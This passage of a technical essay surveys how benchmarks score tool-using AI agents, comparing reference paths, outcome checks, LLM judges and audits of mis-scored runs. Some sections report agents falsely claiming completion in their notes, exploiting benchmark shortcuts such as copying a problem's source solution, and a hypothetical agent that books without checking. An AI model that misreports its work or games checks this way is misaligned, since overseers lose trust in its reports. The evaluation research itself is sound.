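Full TIER is far ahead on every task that needs more than one call. The team blames ToolRL's collapse on its penalties for valid alternatives. But TIER without the execution component doesn't use reference paths either, and it did almost exactly as badly as ToolRL. Much of ToolRL's failure could therefore come from the lack of feedback on whether calls run, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Judging by the percentages, only about ten tasks needed five calls and about ten needed six, so each 90% probably means nine out of ten.

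*EnvFactory* keeps a reference path but gives it only part of the weight:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{state}} - \gamma P_{\text{length}}.$$

$R_{\text{traj}}$ measures how well the calls match the reference, $R_{\text{state}}$ measures whether the database ends in an equivalent state, and $P_{\text{length}}$ penalizes unnecessarily long runs. To build each reference, the method generates several solutions, keeps the best, deletes redundant calls and marks the arguments whose values don't matter. Weighting $R_{\text{traj}}$ and $R_{\text{state}}$ equally ($\alpha=0.5$) worked better than using either alone.

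One likely reason is that many requests only ask for information. They leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing reaches the correct final state. The path term rewards the agent for looking something up. But the mixture doesn't solve the room-booking problem. The free/busy run and the blind run each match one of the three calls in the Ana-first run. If $R_{\text{traj}}$ is the share of reference calls that a run makes and $\alpha=0.5$, both get $0.5\times\frac{1}{3}+0.5\approx0.67$. Any length penalty would favour the blind run because it is shorter.

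In both experiments, rewarding only the result was a poor way to train. TIER added checks on each call and *EnvFactory* added a reference path, but neither tested the other's addition, so they don't show whether the path is still needed once a program checks the calls. A long series of zeros gives a model little to learn from, but the zeros may still be accurate benchmark scores.

### Showing the judge one solution

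When no program can check the result, evaluators often use an LLM judge guided by a reference run. *Choosing Before Acting*, which trains a model to compare possible next tool calls, uses GPT-4o in this way. The judge receives the user's request, a reference run, and the agent's run and final response, but not the name of the method that produced them. Under its prompt, the judge should assess whether the agent completed the task instead of whether it copied the reference run, and should accept other tools or orders that satisfy the task. It should penalize invalid arguments, missing steps and unsupported conclusions.

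The judge gives a score from 0 to 10 and one of three verdicts. "Yes" is for scores above 7, "partial" for scores from 4 up to 7, and "no" for anything lower. (As printed, the rules give no verdict for a score of exactly 7.) The reported success rate counts both "yes" and "partial":

$$\text{TSR}=\frac{N_{\text{yes}}+N_{\text{partial}}}{N_{\text{valid}}}.$$

$N_{\text{valid}}$ is the number of runs for which the program could read the judge's reply.

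This definition of success is generous. The guideline for scores of 4 to 6 describes a run that covers the main stages "but is incomplete". An agent that reads both calendars but never books the room might fit that description and count as a success. The definition can also change a ranking. If one agent gets 30 "yes" and 20 "partial" verdicts in 100 runs and another gets 40 and 5, the first leads by 50% to 45%, although the second completed more tasks. The paper's own method has an average success rate of 49.70%. The team also recorded a strict rate that counts only "yes", but didn't publish it, so the effect on their results is unknown.

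The judge also has limited evidence, because the program cuts every tool observation to 500 characters to keep the prompt short. If Ben's calendar is longer than that, the entry for Tuesday at 10 may be missing, and then the judge can't verify that Ben was free. The prompt also includes an instruction to overlook simulator failures when the tool and arguments were reasonable, so a run can pass even if the simulator never returned the information the task needed.

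The published results don't show whether the reference run biases the judge, which is told that the run is only one solution. They cover 12 methods in six combinations of benchmark and model. In each combination, the ranking of methods by how well their tools match the references is close to the ranking by judged success, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. A biased judge could produce this correlation, but so could an unbiased one, since good agents may both choose tools similar to those in the references and complete more tasks.

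*Choosing Before Acting* doesn't test for this bias, but the test would be simple. The same judge could assess the free/busy run three times: with no reference, with the Ana-first run as the reference, and with another free/busy run as the reference. If its verdicts differed systematically between these settings over many tasks, the reference would be influencing them. Human verdicts would still be needed to show which setting was most accurate, because a reference can also help a judge notice a missing step.

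### Judging without a reference path

*MCP-AgentBench*, by Guo, Xu and colleagues, gives its judge, o3-mini, a reference answer but no reference path. The benchmark has 600 requests and 188 tools, which run on servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The judge receives the request, the reference answer and the agent's answer, and returns pass or fail. It ignores formatting and extra detail as long as the answer meets the user's main need.

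Successful runs still help to produce the reference answers. A language model attempts each request several times, and a judge estimates how often it succeeds. Experts then review the requests with low pass rates and correct the request or the answer. If the model makes the same mistake on most attempts and the judge misses it, the request won't look difficult and may never reach an expert. The reference also records what was correct on the day of annotation, so it becomes outdated if the answer changes.

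To check the judge, Guo and colleagues had three experts assess 60 answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judge agreed with the expert majority on 55 of them (91.67%), though with so few answers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 96%. All three experts agreed with one another on 86.67%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.734 between the judge and the majority. These figures imply that about four in five answers received the same verdict, either pass or fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed only about half of the benchmark, so the sample may have been unusually one-sided and easier to judge.

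The experts confirmed that the judge usually assesses answers as people do. They did not test whether it can assess changes to records, because the benchmark leaves out such tasks, for example a room booking or a hotel request. The team kept 33 of its initial 369 servers, excluding any that must store earlier changes because these are hard to reset and score reproducibly.

TRACE, the method in *Beyond the Final Answer*, judges the path without any reference. It stores each tool call with its input and output in an "evidence bank". After a correct final answer, an LLM judge selects the smallest part of the bank that supports the answer. If $\mathcal{E}$ is all the evidence and $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ is the necessary part, the efficiency of a run is

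$$\text{Eff}(\tau)=\frac{|\mathcal{E}_{\min}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}.$$

The judge also looks for hallucinations, which are thoughts that the earlier evidence doesn't support, and checks whether the agent adapts when a tool is unavailable.

An Ana-first run with an extra look-up of the room's capacity would score 3/4 for efficiency, because one of its four calls would be unnecessary. The ordinary Ana-first run and the free/busy run would both score 1, even though the free/busy run is shorter. This is because TRACE looks only for unnecessary steps within the agent's own route. The blind run would probably score 1 too. But if that agent wrote "both are free" before booking, the hallucination check should flag the claim, since nothing in the evidence bank would support it.

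The team tested TRACE on runs into which GPT-4o had inserted unnecessary steps and false claims. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, TRACE identified unnecessary steps with 94.64% accuracy. The same model reached 86.08% when it read the whole log without an evidence bank. TRACE's efficiency scores also varied little across valid runs that differed only in the order of their calls, averaging 98.68 with a standard deviation of 1.26. PIPA, an earlier method that checks whether each step is consistent with the previous ones, averaged 77.31 with a standard deviation of 9.96.

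Planted mistakes may be easier to find than the mistakes agents make on their own. When four models used TRACE to rate successful runs by Llama-3.3-70B, their average efficiency scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. No human ratings show which model was closest, but benchmarks could reach rather different conclusions depending on which of these models they used as the judge.

*DynSTEER* checks intermediate stages instead. Before the agent starts, a language model drafts several plans from the task description and the list of tools. The program keeps the milestones and ordering rules that appear in a majority of the valid plans. It also lists forbidden actions. As the agent works, a milestone counts only after all its prerequisites are complete, and judges then score that stage of the run.

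Majority voting can miss a requirement that agents can meet with different tools. Suppose three of six plans check availability by reading calendars and the other three query free/busy. A milestone needs four votes, so if the program treats the two methods as different milestones, it drops both, and the blind run meets every remaining requirement. If four plans read calendars, the program keeps that milestone and the free/busy run fails it. The rule that stops a run after 16 observations without progress through the milestones could also cut off an agent on a valid route that the plans missed.

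The three methods report quite different kinds of agreement, so their percentages aren't comparable.

| Method | What the researchers compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | The judge's pass/fail verdicts and the majority of three experts | 91.67% |
| TRACE, with Claude Sonnet 4 | Steps the judge called unnecessary and steps planted in the runs | 94.64% |
| *DynSTEER* | Tool operations in the generated milestones and in experts' milestones | F1 of 82.9% |

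Only the first figure compares verdicts on agents' real work with human verdicts. *DynSTEER* mainly reports that its scores separate models more widely than whole-run scores do, but the wider separation could come from better detection of mistakes or from larger errors in the scores. Both kinds of scores put five of the six pairs of models in the same order on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of everyday tool use, and four of six on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs.

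### Booking without looking

The main objection to scoring by result is that an agent can get the right result without doing what the task requires. The blind run passes because Ana and Ben happen to be free.

Repeating the task doesn't show whether an agent checks that Ben is free before booking. ThinkingBox restores the same records before each attempt, so an agent that always books without checking would pass all 20 times. It would fail a second version of the task, identical except that Ben is busy, because the correct result is then no booking. Requiring an agent to pass both versions also excludes one that never books anything.

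A benchmark can also require the intermediate check itself, which catches different mistakes than the other remedy does. Before the booking call, the log must contain results that show whether Ana and Ben are each free on Tuesday at 10. The rule should specify the information the agent has to obtain, because a rule that required the calendar reader by name would be path match again, and the free/busy run would fail.

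| What the agent does | Right result when both are free | Right result in both versions | Checks both people before booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks with any suitable tool, then decides | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Books without looking | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Looks, but books regardless | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Books, looks, then cancels if someone is busy | Pass | Pass | Fail |

An agent that reads the calendars but ignores them passes the required check, so only the version with Ben busy catches it. An agent that books first and cancels later ends with the right records in both versions, but it may have sent an invitation or kept a colleague from booking the room. Using both remedies is therefore safest when the instruction makes an action conditional.

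Someone still has to write the requirements. *DynSTEER* generates them automatically, but it found only 75.3% of the forbidden actions on the experts' list for ToolSandbox. Unless a person added the rest, about a quarter of the prohibitions would go unenforced, which is a large share when the rules protect privacy or prevent irreversible payments.

Another approach is to build the requirement into the software, as *DetourBench* does by making the final action unavailable until the agent has opened the relevant records. A booking tool designed like this would block the blind run. That may be good design for a real office, but a benchmark built this way can't measure whether an agent would have checked without being forced to. Opening a record also doesn't prove that the agent used it. For four tasks, *DetourBench* changed one fact and verified that the correct decision changed too, which at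 least confirms that the information matters.

### Measuring wasted effort

An evaluation that scores success separately can still use a reference path to measure how much unnecessary work an agent did. A mistake in the reference path then distorts the efficiency score but doesn't cause a valid solution to be marked as a failure.

*DetourBench* computes its reference instead of recording one. Each task has a finite number of resources to open and actions to take, and each attempt to open or do something counts as one access. A program searches all the reachable states and finds the smallest number of accesses that leads to success, $L_o$. If a successful agent makes $C$ accesses, its attainment is

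$$A=\frac{L_o}{C}.$$

For a task with a minimum of 12, an agent that succeeds in 15 accesses has an attainment of 0.80.

The same search can measure how close a failed run came to completing the task. If $R$ is the smallest number of further accesses needed to finish, the agent's progress is $1-R/L_o$. An agent that stops three accesses short of completing the 12-access task has made 75% progress. If the agent has made an irreversible wrong choice, no further accesses can complete the task, so the benchmark records that outcome separately.

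Five models attempted 25 tasks three times each, for 375 episodes. Their success rates ranged from 58.7% to 96.0% and their average attainment on successful runs from 0.803 to 0.890, but the models ranked differently on the two measures. On eight tasks, every model succeeded every time, so success rates couldn't distinguish them. The models' attainment on these tasks still differed by 0.07 to 0.19, which was three to nine times the variation between repeated attempts by the same model.

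However, the benchmark doesn't fully separate success from efficiency, because it stops an agent after about 1.5 times the minimum number of accesses. A successful run therefore can't have an attainment much below 0.67, and an agent that would have succeeded by a longer route counts as a failure. Of the 99 failed runs, 95 ran out of accesses, and 47 of those ended within two accesses of the goal. Some of the difference in success rates may therefore reflect differences in efficiency, and a larger allowance would help to separate the two.

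A second experiment in *DetourBench* shows what information about the path can add to a success rate. Four models answered questions about legal provisions and could use a view that showed the provisions as they stood at a given time. One version of each task included a sentence mentioning this view, and the other omitted it. Without the sentence, Claude Opus 4.8's use of the view fell from 77% of episodes to 2%, and its success rate fell from 85% to 42%. It must therefore have succeeded without the view in at least 40% of these episodes. The number of irrelevant provisions it read rose from 1.0 to 4.2 per episode. An outcome check would record the lower success rate but not the extra reading.

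Even a computed minimum isn't always a fair target. The search program has complete information about the task, while the agent may have to open two similar files to find out which is relevant. Opening the extra file counts as waste even if it was a sensible step. Attainment is therefore better for comparing agents on the same tasks than for deciding whether a particular step was reasonable.

Most open-ended tasks are too large for an exhaustive search, so a recorded run may be the only baseline available. Agents can then beat the reference, as the free/busy run does by using one fewer call than the Ana-first run. When success is judged separately, this does not count against the agent and shows that the recorded route was longer than necessary.

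## Auditing failed runs and reporting the uncertainty

Wider labels, merged references and outcome checks all still mis-score some runs, and a benchmark's scores alone don't show how many. To find out, people have to audit the benchmark by reading a sample of the logs and deciding for themselves whether the agent did the task in each one.

### Reading a sample of the failures

Most audits start with the failed runs, because a valid run counts as a failure if its path is missing from the reference set. Reviewers draw a sample, read each log in full, and sort the runs into four categories.

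| Category | Example from the room-booking task |
|---|---|
| Agent error | The agent books the room for 11 instead of 10 |
| Valid solution | The free/busy run, which failed because it never opened the calendars |
| Broken task | The booking system no longer lists the room, so no agent could book it |
| Unclear | The log omits what the calendar reader returned |

A failed run counts as wrongly failed only if its solution was valid. Failing a broken task isn't the agent's fault either, but no one completed the task, so its makers should repair or remove it instead of awarding a pass.

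Agents often report success that they haven't achieved, so reviewers need rules about evidence. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed every failed run of GPT-5.5 on 165 website tasks in four settings. Reviewers checked the state of the website first, then screenshots, the results of each action and the final answer. They checked the agent's own notes last and never let them override the other evidence. They could change a failure to a success for an equivalent answer format, harmless extra text or a different order in a list, but not for an unsaved form or a lucky guess. This strictness was sensible because, in one setting, the agent's notes claimed 100% completion in seven failed runs, yet none of the 40 runs that reviewers could analyse after the agent ran out of steps was complete.

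Some failures are ambiguous even with a complete log. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of web-search agents, started with 1,674 runs that an LLM judge had marked wrong. It excluded answers that differed from the key only in an alias, a unit or rounding, questions with several defensible answers, and logs with missing parts, which left 1,243 runs. Counting all 1,674 as agent errors would have overstated the number of errors, by an amount that depends on how many of the 431 excluded runs were valid.

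Reviewers may also lean towards a verdict they have already seen. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, therefore hid the benchmark's verdict, the expected answer and the model's name from the two people who labelled 120 customer-service runs from τ²-Bench. They still agreed on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in only 84% of runs. They agreed on whether it had followed the company's policy in 65% of runs, and in 74% after they met to settle the criteria.

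What reviewers can conclude depends on how they choose the sample. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, but the 59.4% can't be extrapolated to the tasks that OpenAI didn't audit. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected set of questions about long documents, drew its corrections from questions that one system had answered confidently but scored zero on. The paper acknowledges that this finds errors efficiently but leaves the overall error rate unmeasured.

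A random sample finds fewer errors per hour of reading than a targeted search, but it can support an estimate of the error rate. Both are worth using if the report keeps their results separate. For the targeted search, *Good Benchmarks* (2026) recommends checking what the failures have in common, such as whether several agents converge on the same wrong answer. If unrelated agents keep giving the same answer, the answer key may be wrong.

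### Four tool-calling benchmarks

Vaghasiya and colleagues compared benchmark verdicts with expert verdicts on 496 tasks, including both passes and failures. The experts disagreed with the benchmark on 92 tasks, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | How it scores | Tasks | Disagreements | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench Retail | Database state and wording | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge checks claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
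| Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard v4 | Form of calls and simulator state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

The review took 89 hours, or about 11 minutes per task. If all three experts read every log, each spent less than four minutes per log on average, which is short for a run with many calls. Because the team tested only one agent on each benchmark, the error rates can't show whether a benchmark scores some agents more harshly than others, which is what matters for a ranking.

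For τ²-Bench, the paper reports the direction of the errors. Eight of the 11 were wrongly failed runs and three were wrongly passed. Its example of a wrongly failed run is the $708 flight question described earlier. That error comes from a wrong key and a text check, not from a missing path. (A question about flights is also an odd example for the retail tasks, so it may not be one of the eight.)

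In the example of a wrongly passed run, a customer asks to return two orders, and the agent hands the customer to a human without using the return tool. The run passes because the expected database is the same as the starting one and no other check requires a return. *Veritas* (2026), a system for generating and testing checkers, reports the same weakness on some τ²-Bench tasks, where the checker can't tell a correct run from doing nothing. The paper by Vaghasiya and colleagues doesn't explain why the expected database was unchanged. If the shop's policy forbade the returns, the handoff may have been right.

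An error rate from a single set of runs is also incomplete when the score varies from one set to the next. The team ran the same model on LiveMCPBench's 95 tasks 23 times. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If every task had an independent 69.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points. The real scores varied at least that much, so either most tasks could easily have passed or failed on any given run, or something affected many tasks at once.

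The cause could be the agent or the judge. Each time, the agent made new attempts and the scoring program had a language model rewrite the criteria for every task before judging. Vaghasiya and colleagues acknowledge that full reruns mix the two sources. Separating them would require judging one fixed set of logs repeatedly.

They also built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which uses code to check facts such as whether a file exists and uses an LLM judge only for qualities such as clear communication. The judge can't overrule a failed check. Across 70 tasks and six models, the benchmark agreed with experts on 401 of 420 verdicts (95.5%). In all 19 disagreements, the benchmark failed a run that the experts had passed. The agreement is high partly because the tasks were easy. The experts passed 365 of the 420 runs, so a benchmark that passed every run would have agreed with them 86.9% of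 the time.

The results for each model are more revealing. With no wrongly passed runs, coverage is simply the benchmark's passes divided by the experts' passes.

| Model | Benchmark passes | Expert passes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet-4.6 | 66 | 66 | 1.00 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 | 0.94 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 | 0.97 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 64 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 | 64 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 41 | 0.90 |

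The experts judged that GLM-5, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-4o-mini each completed 64 tasks, but their benchmark scores differed by up to four tasks. Sonnet-4.6's lead over MiniMax-M3 also disappears in the experts' count. These numbers are small, but even a benchmark with 95.5% agreement can create gaps between equally good agents.

### Missing paths, wrong keys and text checks

An audit can find many wrongly failed runs even if each task has only one valid solution, because the answer key may be wrong or a program may reject a correct answer for its wording. Adding more reference runs would not fix either problem.

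*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating these causes. It audits 150 published failed runs from five benchmarks of website and desktop tasks.

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Valid solutions | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena (websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
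| WorkArena (office software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The other 122 failures were agent errors. The benchmarks mis-scored 23 runs, or 15.3%, with a 95% range of 10.4% to 22.0%. This rate depends on the mix of benchmarks, which the team set by quota.

The eight valid OSWorld runs solved the task in a way the checker missed. The five valid WebArena runs gave acceptable answers that a text comparison rejected, including one that correctly listed five book recommendations. The paper doesn't state a cause for the three valid VisualWebArena runs. The clearest count of scoring errors caused by multiple valid solutions is therefore eight of 57 OSWorld failures, or 14%, with a range of about 7% to 25%.

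OSWorld checks the final state of a computer, not the steps the agent took to reach it. An outcome check can still depend on the agent using one particular method if, for example, it looks for a setting in the file that the usual method changes. A benchmark that compares each step with a logged run would probably reject a larger share of valid solutions, but this audit included no such benchmark.

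The two audits already discussed are less helpful here. Vaghasiya and colleagues list "trajectory lock-in", where a scorer accepts only the expected route, as one cause of error, but do not count it separately. Gan and colleagues found 47 successes that the checker had missed across their four settings. They attribute these to strict formatting, overlooked changes on the website and problems with how the agent stopped, but do not give a count for each cause.

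Coding benchmarks have a related problem when the instructions are vague. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), engineers rated 58 verdicts on coding tasks. They judged five to be wrong, all of them failure verdicts on tasks whose description left out details that the reference solution contained. A reviewer could call these runs valid alternatives, since they did what the description asked, or call the tasks broken. Auditors need a rule for such cases before they start reading, or their counts will depend on who read which run.

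Some audits find fewer errors. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which studies why agents fail, classified 95.0% of 940 failures as substantive and 3.1% as artefacts of the harness. But its manual check of 20 test environments found that six had a wrong expected value or an unclear output format, so agents may have failed some of these tasks because of those flaws.

Dong and colleagues also show how much an audit can depend on its reviewers. Two language models labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those 104, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to one model to 20.2% according to one human group. These runs were harder than average, but the gap between reviewers is about as wide as the statistical range for the whole audit.

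The number of wrongly failed runs an audit finds also depends on the evidence in the log. Without screenshots, one model found 8 such runs instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10. A benchmark that publishes logs with little evidence can therefore look more accurate than it is, because reviewers can't prove that its verdicts are wrong.

### Reading the passes too

Dong and colleagues sampled only failed runs, so they could not find runs that were wrongly passed. The blind run would not have been in such a sample if the benchmark had passed it.

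Coding benchmarks show how much an audit of failed runs can miss. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from the benchmark, where the most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests still supply an email address, so an agent could pass without solving the main problem.

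Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for passes of this kind in 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. Their LLM judge had to establish from the records that the benchmark exposed a shortcut, the agent used it, and the result got credit. If the scoring program was at fault, the agent didn't need to have done anything clever. On one benchmark, an empty submission received full marks.

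On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, the judge flagged 331 of 494 passing runs (67%), mostly because the agent had found the problem's source paper and copied its solution. In a manually labelled subset, scores were 0.447 lower on a scale from 0 to 1 when agents had no access to the source. Copying can be valid on some tasks, but this benchmark was meant to test whether agents could work out the solution themselves.

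Most of the other benchmarks had far lower rates, from 0% to about 22%, although AutoLab also reached 67%, on only 36 runs. For five benchmarks, the team had selected runs that already looked suspicious, so those rates don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole. The judge also missed 9 of the 38 real cases of copying in a set of 53 runs that people had labelled. It flagged 31 of those runs, and 29 were real cases.

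Wrong failures and wrong passes can largely cancel each other out. In Im's study, τ²-Bench passed 53.4% of 2,160 runs. The human labels imply that it wrongly failed 11.2% of all runs and wrongly passed 7.0%. Auditing only the failures would have raised the success rate to about 65%, while auditing the passes as well puts it at about 58%.

Having a language model read the runs would be cheaper, but Im's results show why someone must test the model first. The study's basic judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict on 98.2% of runs when it judged them twice, but it passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the benchmark had failed. Counting those 929 as valid would have produced a success rate of 96%, far above the human estimate. GPT-4.1 mini is an old, small model, but even the study's strongest judge, without the policy document, passed six of 11 runs in which the agent had made a forbidden change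 to the records. With the document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the correct runs.

### Correcting a score

Once reviewers have read a random sample of failures, the correction is simple arithmetic. Suppose an agent makes 200 runs, of which 96 pass and 104 fail. Reviewers read 50 of the failures, chosen at random, and find that 10 are valid. If the same share of all 104 failures is valid, the benchmark wrongly failed about 20.8 runs. The corrected success rate is

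$$\hat s=\frac{96+104\times\frac{10}{50}}{200}=\frac{116.8}{200}=58.4\%,$$

compared with an original score of 48%.

Ten out of 50 is 20%, but with a sample this small, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, runs from 11.2% to 33.0%. Using those two values in the formula instead of 10/50 gives a corrected score of about 54% to 65%. This range is slightly too wide because the reviewers have read almost half of the failures, leaving only 54 unknown. Allowing for that narrows it to roughly 55% to 63%.

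Both ranges describe only how the agent did on these 200 runs. If the 200 tasks are a random sample from a larger set, and the aim is to predict success on the whole set, the range widens to about 50% to 66%.

The calculation depends on three assumptions, and each can change the answer noticeably:

- **The sample is random.** If reviewers picked failures that looked unfair, the 20% would be too high for the rest. The true number of wrongly failed runs could then be anywhere from the 10 they found to 64, if every unread failure were valid.
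- **The reviewers are reliable.** Suppose they accept every valid run but also accept 5% of the invalid ones by mistake. A result of 10 in 50 then implies that about 15.8% of failures are valid, which lowers the estimate to 56.2%.
- **There are no wrongly passed runs.** If reviewers also read 50 passes and found five invalid, about 9.6 of the 96 passes would have to come off, and the estimate would fall to 53.6%.

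Auditors also have to decide how to count unclear runs. If three of the 40 rejected runs were unclear, counting them as valid would raise the estimate from 58.4% to 61.5%. It is better to report both figures than only one.

In *SWE-Duel* (2026), one coding agent plants a bug and another tries to repair it. Two of the paper's authors read a random 50 of the 158 failed repairs that broke nothing else. They found 45 real failures, three valid repairs and two ambiguous cases. The estimated rate of wrongly failed runs was therefore 6.0%, with a range of 2.1% to 16.2%. If the ambiguous repairs were also valid, it would be 10%. All three valid repairs came from two tasks where the hidden test required an unnecessarily specific solution. The range may be too narrow because it assumes the 50 runs are independent.

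The correction applies only to the agent whose runs the reviewers read. In the worked example, the benchmark accepted about 82% of that agent's valid solutions (96 of 116.8), but the share could be quite different for another agent. Applying the same 20% correction to every agent's failures would leave their order unchanged, because a higher original score would always give a higher corrected score, and a biased ranking would then appear to have been checked.

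Reading 50 failures per agent takes a lot of work when there are many agents. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) tests a compromise in which an LLM judge scores every run and people label a random 12% of them. The difference between the human and judge verdicts in that sample is used to correct the judge's average score. In simulations, the corrected score was off by about 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.188 when the correction used the judge's error rates from 600 separately labelled runs. Checking a judge on the runs it is scoring therefore appears to work much better than relying on its past accuracy.

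### When the audit itself goes wrong

An audit also relies on programs and decisions, so it can contain mistakes that don't show in its results. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the mistakes in their own audit of five safety benchmarks with two language models. They edited the test questions and checked whether scores changed only when the meaning did. Reading agents' logs is a different task, but similar mistakes could easily occur there. The right-hand column of the table gives invented examples.

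| What went wrong for Li and colleagues | A similar mistake in an audit of runs |
|---|---|
| An edit changed a field that the scoring program never read | Someone adds the free/busy run to the references, but the scorer loads the old file |
| A program couldn't read 56% of one model's answers and counted them as wrong | A program counts illegible reviewer notes as agent errors |
| A scorer reversed a benchmark's convention for the correct answer | A spreadsheet swaps the codes for valid and invalid |
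| A calculation of uncertainty separated results that belonged to the same question | An analysis treats original and corrected scores as if they came from different tasks |
| One measure had opposite meanings on different benchmarks | A team treats every rise in scores as an improvement, although rejecting blind runs should lower them |

The first mistake is especially easy to miss. If the scorer never loads the new reference, the scores stay the same, and the team may conclude that missing paths hardly matter.

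Reversing the convention had a larger effect. On a test of social bias, one model preferred the stereotyped sentence almost every time, yet its apparent score of 99% suggested near-perfect fairness.

The team introduced another mistake while making repairs. To score a test of toxic language, they compared the probabilities of two possible answers, but the program returned only the 50 most likely words. Usually neither answer was among them, so the program gave the same default verdict. The measured effect of some edits became exactly zero, and the team noticed only when they looked at the raw probabilities. Auditors of runs can take a similar precaution by rescoring a few known cases after every repair. In the room-booking task, the free/busy run should now pass and the blind run should still fail.

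Li and colleagues recommend publishing a history of the errors found during an audit. Each entry should include how the team found the error, which results it affected, what readers would have believed, whether a repair had introduced the error, and how the numbers changed afterwards. They base this list on a single case study and don't claim that it is complete.

### What to report with a score

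A benchmark that uses successful runs as references can publish most of the following with little extra work, because the scoring program already has the information.

| What to report | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Path match and outcome score side by side | Marks lost because of the route alone, and matching runs with the wrong result |
| Successful runs that don't match, as their own category | Valid paths missing from the references |
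| The models or people that supplied the references | An advantage for agents that work like the source |
| The number of references for each task | Tasks whose key depends on a single run |
| Results without references from the model under test | Credit for resembling the model's own earlier runs |
| Equivalence rules and scorer version | Score changes that come from the scoring, not the agent |
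| Audit results for both failures and passes | Wrong verdicts that remain |
| Scores from repeated runs | Gaps that could be due to chance |

The two scores are most useful when the report also shows how they overlap. Suppose path match compares only tool names, and the Ana-first run is the reference.

| | Right final booking | Wrong or missing booking |
|---|---|---|
| Path matches | Ana-first run | The right tools, but the wrong hour |
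| Path doesn't match | Free/busy run, blind run | Both calendars read, but no booking |

The bottom-left cell is the best place to look for missing references, but someone has to read its runs before adding any to the reference set, because that cell also contains the blind run.

The average number of references per task can hide how many tasks have only one. If half the tasks have one reference and half have five, the average is three. The report should therefore give the number for each task, or at least the share of tasks with only one.

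Removing a model's own runs from the references is a good test, but it also leaves fewer references, which could lower any agent's score. In Sahoo and colleagues' test, scores fell by about two points on average. A fairer comparison would include a separate test that removes the same number of other models' runs, to check whether the score falls by less.

The scorer version should include the judge model and its instructions. LiveMCPBench's default judge is GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model than its paper recommends, so two teams can publish LiveMCPBench scores that came from different judges.

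Corrected scores should appear next to the original ones, with the rules for correction, so that readers can see whether the audit changed a comparison. Gan and colleagues do this. In one comparison, the original scores credited GPT-5.5 with 49 completed tasks under a 15-step limit and 43 under a 25-step limit. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57. The checker had missed nine successes under the shorter limit and 14 under the longer one, so scoring errors caused almost all of the apparent decline.
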